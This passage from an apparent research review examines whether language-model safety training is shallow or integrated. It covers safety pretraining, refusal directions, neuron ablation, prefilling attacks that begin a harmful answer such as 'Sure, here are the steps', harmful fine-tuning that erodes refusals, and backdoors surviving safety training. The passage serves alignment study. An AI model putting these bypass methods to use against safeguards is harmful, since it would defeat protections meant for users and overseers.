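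The model that had practiced since pretraining caught 91 percent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 percent for the control. Both remained safe after further training on harmless mathematics. After training on harmful examples, the control quickly lost the behavior, while the other model mostly kept it.

This durability depended on two precautions. The researchers had mixed a few of the original safety examples into the new training data, and they started each answer with the token that normally opens a verdict. Removing both precautions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 20.75 percent after the harmless training and from 7 to 79.5 percent after the harmful training. Because the experiment removed them together, it doesn't show how much depended on the opening token. Still, a habit practiced throughout pretraining may rely heavily on one token to start it, which would mean that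 a behavior can have a very concentrated trigger without being a late addition.

### Lasting safety without early training

Durable safety can also come from late training, which is a more serious problem for step 2 of the inference. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one of the Safety Pretraining models as a teacher for SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote its own answers to safety prompts and training moved its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's.

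The table shows the average rate of harmful answers on four tests, before and after the researchers trained each model further on mathematics.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Ordinary model with safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student corrected on its own answers | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% |

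The two student models had the same teacher and looked almost equally safe before the mathematics training. Afterward, one gave harmful answers three times as often as the other. Neither had learned safety in pretraining, so the difference came from how they learned it later. Testing their behavior before the mathematics training would not have revealed this difference.

When harmful examples made up 10 percent of the later training data, the better student was still somewhat safer than the ordinary post-trained model, but at 20 percent or more its advantage disappeared. The safety-pretrained model remained much safer at that level.

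Some of that model's apparent robustness may reflect weak abilities, because a model that can't write a useful answer can't write a harmful one either. It averaged 27.4 percent on four general tests, compared with 48.2 percent for the better student. The safety data may not have caused the low scores. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on similar text. Those models scored similarly low on several of these tests, whether the rewritten safety material was introduced at the start or never.

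### Spreading refusal on purpose

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to make refusal less concentrated in four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They identified the neurons most closely tied to safe behavior and gradually switched them off during preference training, so the model had to learn to refuse without them. Afterward they switched the neurons back on. They trained on only 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 others.

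The retrained models gave fewer harmful answers to requests reworded in ten different ways. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 42 to 13 percent in Gemma-2-2B and from 53 to 33 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, which improved least. The rate of refusing harmless requests changed by at most 4 percentage points in any model. Removing a refusal direction also became less effective at stopping refusals, even though the training had targeted neurons.

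To check whether switching off those particular neurons mattered, the researchers retrained Gemma in other ways. They then tried again to disable its safety neurons and measured how harmful its answers became on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.71. Preference training alone lowered the score to 0.52, switching off random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50, and the full method lowered it to 0.23. So most of the improvement came from switching off the neurons the model had relied on.

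Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they did not directly measure how spread out refusal became. They found that it depended less on the original neurons. Even so, a couple of thousand examples, added after all other training, made refusal harder to switch off. This counts against treating concentration as a sign of late training, because here the last round of training reduced concentration.

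Scores on TruthfulQA also rose, by 9 to 14 points. Wollschläger and colleagues found the opposite, a drop, after erasing the refusal direction, and a change in general caution could explain both results. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared Gemma's control versions on other ability tests, not TruthfulQA, so it's also unclear whether the gain came from spreading refusal out or from more preference training.

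### Spread, durability and good conduct

Few of these studies measured both a model's internal form and its durability. Sam and colleagues measured both while varying when safety data entered pretraining. They introduced the Safety Pretraining ingredients at the start, after 20 percent of the text, after 60 percent, or never, and used only safe text before that point. They then tested how well a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful web text using each model's activations.

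Introducing safety data at the earliest point gave the cleanest separation, especially when the data included tags for harmful content. But the model that stayed safest under ordinary use after further training on mathematics first received safety data about 20 percent of the way through its initial training. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data may integrate more deeply once a model has a stable grasp of language, though they did not test this. A later start also means less total safety data, but the amount can't fully explain the results, because more data did not consistently make the models safer.

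The two measures may disagree because separating safe from harmful text tests only whether the model recognizes harm, not how it responds. When the researchers generated text with a method that discards continuations the model itself marks as harmful, the earliest start did become the safest. That method uses the model's recognition directly to choose text, so accurate recognition matters more.

It is still unknown whether spreading refusal out makes it last. Nguyen and colleagues measured spread but did not train their models further, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko excluded attacks by harmful fine-tuning from their study. The most direct experiment would be to give Nguyen and colleagues' nine models the same extra training in mathematics and see which ones keep refusing.

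How evenly refusal is spread across a model's components does not always match how well the model behaves. In Gemma, plain imitation and preference optimization both produced refusals with fairly even effects across the components that Nguyen and colleagues patched, but one model gave harmful answers to 44.2 percent of the disguised requests and the other to 3.4 percent. Both refused about a third of the harmless requests. The version trained on reasons had less even effects and refused almost no harmless requests, but it still answered 38.6 percent of the disguised harmful ones.

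## Theories of what pretraining and post-training each contribute

Step 2 of the inference assumes that a concentrated behavior came late and separately, so it depends on what post-training does to a model. Researchers have proposed at least six theories about this, and papers often cite several together as if they described a single weakness. In *Beyond Safe Data*, for instance, Li and colleagues call post-training alignment "fundamentally shallow". They cite the small share of safety-critical neurons, the single refusal direction, changes limited to the first few tokens of an answer, and a tendency to revert toward pretraining. These are separate claims about components, activations, positions in the text and persistence, and a behavior can be shallow in one of these ways but not in the others.

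### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues got a pretrained model to follow instructions well by training it on only 1,000 examples. They concluded that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*).

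If that is right, most of the difference between a base model and its assistant should lie in the choice of words. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested this on Llama 2. They froze every layer of the base model and adjusted only the output matrix W, which converts the final *h* into a score for each possible next token:

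scores = (W + ΔW) h

They trained ΔW to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the finished chat model. The table compares the result with the base model, a base model trained on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples, and the chat model. All figures are percentages, and lower is better on the first two tests.

| Test | Size | Base | 1,000 examples | New output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
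| Harmful requests answered | 7B | 66 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| | 13B | 80 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxic output | 7B | 77 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| | 13B | 85 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| School mathematics | 7B | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| | 13B | 6.6 | 11.4 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 34 | 42 | 66 | 68 |
| | 13B | 23 | 51 | 55 | 71 |

The new output layer produced all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, but on average only 58 percent of the improvement in mathematics and 78 percent of that in truthfulness. In one mathematics problem, for example, the adjusted base model was asked for the total cost of some pastries. It set out the right steps in the chat model's style, but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

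The safety result supports the add-on view less strongly than it first appears to, because an output layer can only use information that *h* already contains. The adjusted model refused harmful requests and still answered mathematics problems, so the frozen layers must have distinguished the two in some way. The distinction may be crude, since none of the four tests measured how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. After the 1,000 examples taught them the format of a helpful answer, the models became more willing to answer harmful requests, so learning the format does not by itself make a model safe.

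Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when an output layer can extract it. They propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task T at a performance level δ:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program that can also use a model's weights θ

On this definition, the hypothesis is that for many useful tasks the first number is large and the second is small. The program's length includes the compressed size of any training examples, adapter weights or prompt it needs. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the length of any program the researchers find is only an upper limit on the shortest length.

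Some of these limits are low. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a paragraph of text, raised the accuracy of the base model Olmo 3 32B on school mathematics to 72.2 percent. No base model in the study scored above 29.6 percent without help. Base models usually needed far longer programs to reach their best performance. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits for mathematics, but after post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved it. Post-training apparently shortens the programs needed to reach abilities that the model already had from pretraining. The developers had also included training data for the mathematics test in post-training, which could explain part of the drop.

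None of these tasks concerned safety, and the hypothesis in this form does not imply that a behavior will be concentrated in a few components or spread across many. A short program can be a handful of training examples, and training on them can change every weight in the network, so a behavior can take very little information to specify and still involve the whole model.

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) does predict concentration. It treats safety alignment largely as teaching a model to choose between complying and refusing, a task simple enough that it should need few dedicated parts. Li and Kim found that only 1.3 to 1.4 percent of a model's units were critical to safety alone, but most units served both safety and general usefulness. As in the pruning experiments on Llama 2, the small figure includes only the parts dedicated to refusal, not those it shares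 with other functions.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* offers a causal argument for the same view. In this 2026 paper, researchers disabled the attention heads most critical for reasoning. Classifiers reading the model's activations then did worse on a reasoning task but stayed close to 100 percent on a safety task. The paper concludes that refusals do not rely on reasoning. But the safety task was so easy that the classifiers had scored nearly 100 percent at every layer before any heads were disabled, so disabling almost any set of heads might have left that score intact. The classifiers also measure whether the model recognizes harm, not how it decides to respond. A model could recognize obvious harm without reasoning but still need reasoning to decide what to do in a hard case.

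Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, attribute superficial safety to the training method. Developers often presume that a model will implicitly learn to reason about safety while it learns to refuse. If that presumption is the cause, superficial safety results from current practice rather than from a limit on what post-training can do.

### Wrappers and bypasses

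Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper", a small local transformation of what the pretrained model already computes, and rarely changes the underlying ability.

The researchers tested this on small models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a* and hardly ever *b*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*. The model could therefore get every answer right by counting *a* and adding one, and it seems to have done so. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model restored its ability to count *a* and damaged its new skill.

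The wrapper was clearest when the learning rate was small, as is common in practice, and the old ability offered only a shortcut. When pretraining had included enough counting of *b*, fine-tuning mostly amplified that skill. With a larger learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning could change the underlying computation.

So the wrapper theory predicts a concentrated change when a crude transformation is enough to fit the training data. A refusal would be a wrapper if dangerous-sounding words triggered a stock apology, but an amplified ability if the model used its full understanding of harm. This distinction resembles the difference Reblitz-Richardson found between OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1.

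Jain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to stop using an ability did not delete it. They pretrained models on children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then trained them to stop writing twists. The most effective method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent, the same as in a model that had never seen a twist. But after 30 steps of training to write twists again, the share rose to about half, compared with 31 percent for the model learning twists for the first time.

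Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in GPT-2 medium. They identified MLP neurons that write vectors promoting insults and swear words, then used direct preference optimization to make the model prefer clean continuations. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic vectors hardly changed. Small shifts across many layers had moved *h* away from the region that activates those neurons. The researchers call this a bypass, and they undid it by reactivating the neurons.

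Later measurements support the claim that the old vectors survive training, but not the claim that bypassing them explains most of the drop in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-training activations, which produced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the full reduction in toxicity. Training had slightly shifted the activations of all MLP neurons. Between 52 and 58 percent of them contributed less toxicity than before and most of the others contributed more, so the overall reduction was the small difference between these opposing effects.

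The same study includes a simpler intervention, subtracting a single toxicity direction from *h* at the last layer. Its scores allow a comparison of the two interventions as shares of the reduction that training achieved:

| Model | 256 toxic neurons patched | One direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 50% |

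Preference training thus makes small changes to many neurons, but much of the combined effect lies along one direction. A corrected bypass theory would predict this combination. It would also predict that the suppressed behavior stays recoverable. That is a safety concern but weak evidence about values, since a person who gives up swearing still knows the words.

Both sets of experiments also tested something other than a modern assistant's refusals, since one used toy tasks and the other measured rude completions. Ulurmak and Kurban describe such accounts as hypotheses specific to particular models and interventions, which seems fair.

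### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training can also be shallow in the sense that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. After those tokens, the aligned model's next-token probabilities are close to the base model's. This explains why prefilling works. An attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and the model continues it.

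Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2. The base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, and the new output layer removed nearly all of the difference there. It removed less of the difference later in the answer.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose a judge gives every complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1, and training lowers the average score of the model's own answers. Let H_t be the harm to expect once the model has written its first t tokens:

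H_t = E[harm of the whole answer | first t tokens]

Young proves that the training signal from position t is a covariance, averaged over the possible earlier tokens:

signal at t = Cov(H_t, ∇ log P(token t | earlier tokens))

The second term is the change in the weights that would make a given token more likely. If every available token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training doesn't favor one token over another.

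If the first k tokens of an answer determine how harmful it is, later positions contribute nothing to the training signal, and longer training would not change that. For example, suppose the first token of a two-token answer is equally likely to be "Sorry", which makes the harm score 0, or "Sure", which makes it 1. Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it. The second token doesn't change expected harm, so its position receives no signal. Young proposes penalizing the model for failing to recover from a harmful opening, which creates a signal at every position.

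The proof is sound for the objective it describes, but real training differs in several ways. Imitating example refusals gives a training signal at every token of the refusal. Real answers can also turn harmful late, as when a chemistry lesson gives the dangerous step in its last paragraph. The same weights also process every position, so a change learned at the first token can alter behavior at the hundredth. Young's analysis of the finished model leaves out this effect because it treats the positions separately.

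*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) instead attributes shallowness to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. If so, attacks need not target the opening of an answer. The paper's proposed solution, similar to Young's, is to connect the recognition of harm to recovery throughout the answer.

Token depth does predict one form of concentration. If the first word settles whether a model refuses, everything relevant to that choice has to reach the last token of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. But this only concerns when the model decides, and it may use a little or a lot of what it knows before its first word.

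### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to explain why a little further training can undo alignment. They compare a language model to a file-compression program. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits. When a model of limited size has to compress several collections of text, it does best overall by favoring the largest one.

Their theorem concerns a large pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂, and a small amount of new data. As the new data grows, the model compresses both older sets less well, and the two losses are related roughly as follows:

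rate of loss on D₂ ≈ k × rate of loss on D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

With a trillion tokens of pretraining and a billion tokens of alignment data, the ratio k is 1,000, so the model would lose its alignment about a thousand times as fast as its pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

They tested two consequences. The first is that training a model back toward an earlier state should be easier than training it forward. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by the others. The training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons, although in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. This is fairly weak evidence, because the two directions use different texts and the later checkpoint's answers may be harder to predict.

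The second consequence is that more thoroughly aligned models should rebound faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe. Their higher starting point could explain the faster decline, but not why they ended up less safe. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining data.

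A bigger problem is that the theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets together, while developers train on them one after another. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation.

Backdoors are also hard for the theory to explain, because they can survive safety training even though experimenters install them with relatively little data. They probably survive because safety training rarely includes the trigger and so rarely conflicts with the backdoor. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes a refinement to the theory that fits this explanation, which is that examples with large gradients cause the most reversion because their targets are far from what the aligned model would predict.

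Elasticity does not predict how many components a behavior uses. A behavior taught with little data should be fragile whether it lies along one direction or involves the whole network. The theory would help explain why safety taught in pretraining often lasts longer. It also makes persistence a less reliable guide to values, since a real value taught from a few thousand examples would be as easy to erode as a habit.

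### Sparse updates of nearly full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, but the changes it does make are spread over nearly every weight matrix and are nearly full rank. They theorize that this happens because the model learns from text close to what it would write anyway, so it needs only small corrections.

Several of their results fit this. Supervised training also changed few weights when the examples were selected from the model's own answers, so reinforcement learning as such is not the cause. Two standard techniques for keeping a model near its starting point, a penalty on changed predictions and a cap on the size of each step, made little difference to how many weights changed. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained directly from its base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86 percent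 of the weights were unchanged. In a run where the researchers tracked every step, 72 percent of the weights never changed, 8 percent changed and then returned to their old values, and 20 percent ended up different.

The main objection is that coarse rounding hides many small changes, as explained in the section on measurement. But even if we accept the theory, it predicts light edits throughout the network rather than a compact module for each new behavior. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a separate layer on top.

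Training could add a behavior along a single direction and still produce an update of nearly full rank, because rank counts every independent part of a change, including faint noise. Suppose an update has one part with strength 100 and 4,095 parts with strength 0.01 each. Its rank is 4,096, the maximum for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, yet the first part accounts for 99.996 percent of its squared size.

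### How small an update can be

A short derivation shows why a dominant change of this kind can be so small. Suppose that pretraining has already given the model a recognition direction v, along which harmful requests score high and harmless ones near zero. Post-training then adds an update to one weight matrix W, in the same form as the rank-1 adapters that produced emergent misalignment:

ΔW = c u vᵀ

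Here u is the response, a direction that pushes the model toward refusing, and c sets its strength. For any state *h*, the matrix now produces

(W + ΔW) h = W h + c (v · h) u

If c is 2, and v · h is 3 for a request to build a bomb and 0 for a cake recipe, the update adds 6u for the bomb request and nothing for the recipe.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. Specifying the update takes 8,192 numbers, 4,096 each for u and v, since c can be absorbed into u. That is about 0.05 percent as many numbers as the matrix has entries. The update is small only in this sense, because it generally changes every entry.

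Like those adapters, the update can be this small because it relies on knowledge stored elsewhere in the network. Here v · h has to distinguish a disguised request for nerve gas from a question about storing pesticides safely, which is difficult. If pretraining had not taught the model to recognize harmful requests, v · h might be 1 for every request. The update would then add 2u every time, pushing the model toward refusal whether someone asked how to build a bomb or bake a cake. Teaching it to refuse selectively would first require teaching it to recognize harmful requests, probably through changes to many matrices in many layers.

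Some real training works much this way. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguish aligned from unaligned answers, then started a low-rank safety update inside the subspace of those features. This starting point alone gave the best safety scores among the variants compared. Features from single middle or later layers worked better than features from early layers or from all 26 layers together. Early layers should do worse if the update relies on a signal that takes many layers to compute.

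An update of the same size could make refusal either an add-on or an integrated value. Refusal is an add-on if v responds to a few alarming words and u leads only to a stock apology. It is integrated if v is the model's general representation of harm, which also affects its moral judgments and advice, and later layers use u to decide whether to warn someone as well as whether to refuse. Erasing u would stop the refusals in both cases. Both updates also take 8,192 numbers, so their size has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely helps distinguish the two readings.

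Other tests would distinguish the two models. A researcher could check whether v responds to harm that nobody has requested, as in the earlier example of the hospital software. Erasing v should do little damage in the first model but disturb moral judgment and advice in the second. Erasing u would show whether the model's warnings also depend on u.

The derivation simplifies post-training, which changes many matrices at once and may alter v as well as attach a response to it. But it is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that a truth direction remains after post-training, while the refusal direction is mostly new.

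### Selecting a character

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic argued for a theory of persona selection. To predict text written by many kinds of people, a base model has to learn to portray many kinds of characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example reinforces both the answer it contains and the characters who would plausibly give that answer.

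This theory explains the broad effects of narrow training better than the other five do. Emergent misalignment is the clearest case, because training on insecure code strengthened a malicious character already present in pretraining text. The theory also fits the behavior of the base model Pythia 12B, which refused far more often when given a prompt describing a polite assistant, with no change to its weights.

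Post-training must do more than select a character, since the base model that Drake and Eberstadt steered toward a misaligned persona mostly failed to express it coherently. Long reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may also create habits that no character in the pretraining text had. The theory is also hard to refute, because after almost any surprising result, someone can describe a character who would behave that way. Testing the theory therefore requires predicting in advance which traits will change together.

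Persona selection and the add-on view make nearly opposite predictions about concentration. Under persona selection, choosing among existing characters should take only a small change but affect a great deal of behavior. In the derivation, v would signal that the assistant is about to speak, and u would point toward the chosen character. A single update could then make the model more honest, more polite and more likely to refuse. If refusal is part of a character, strengthening or weakening it at its source should also change the character's other traits, even in conversations where there is nothing to refuse.
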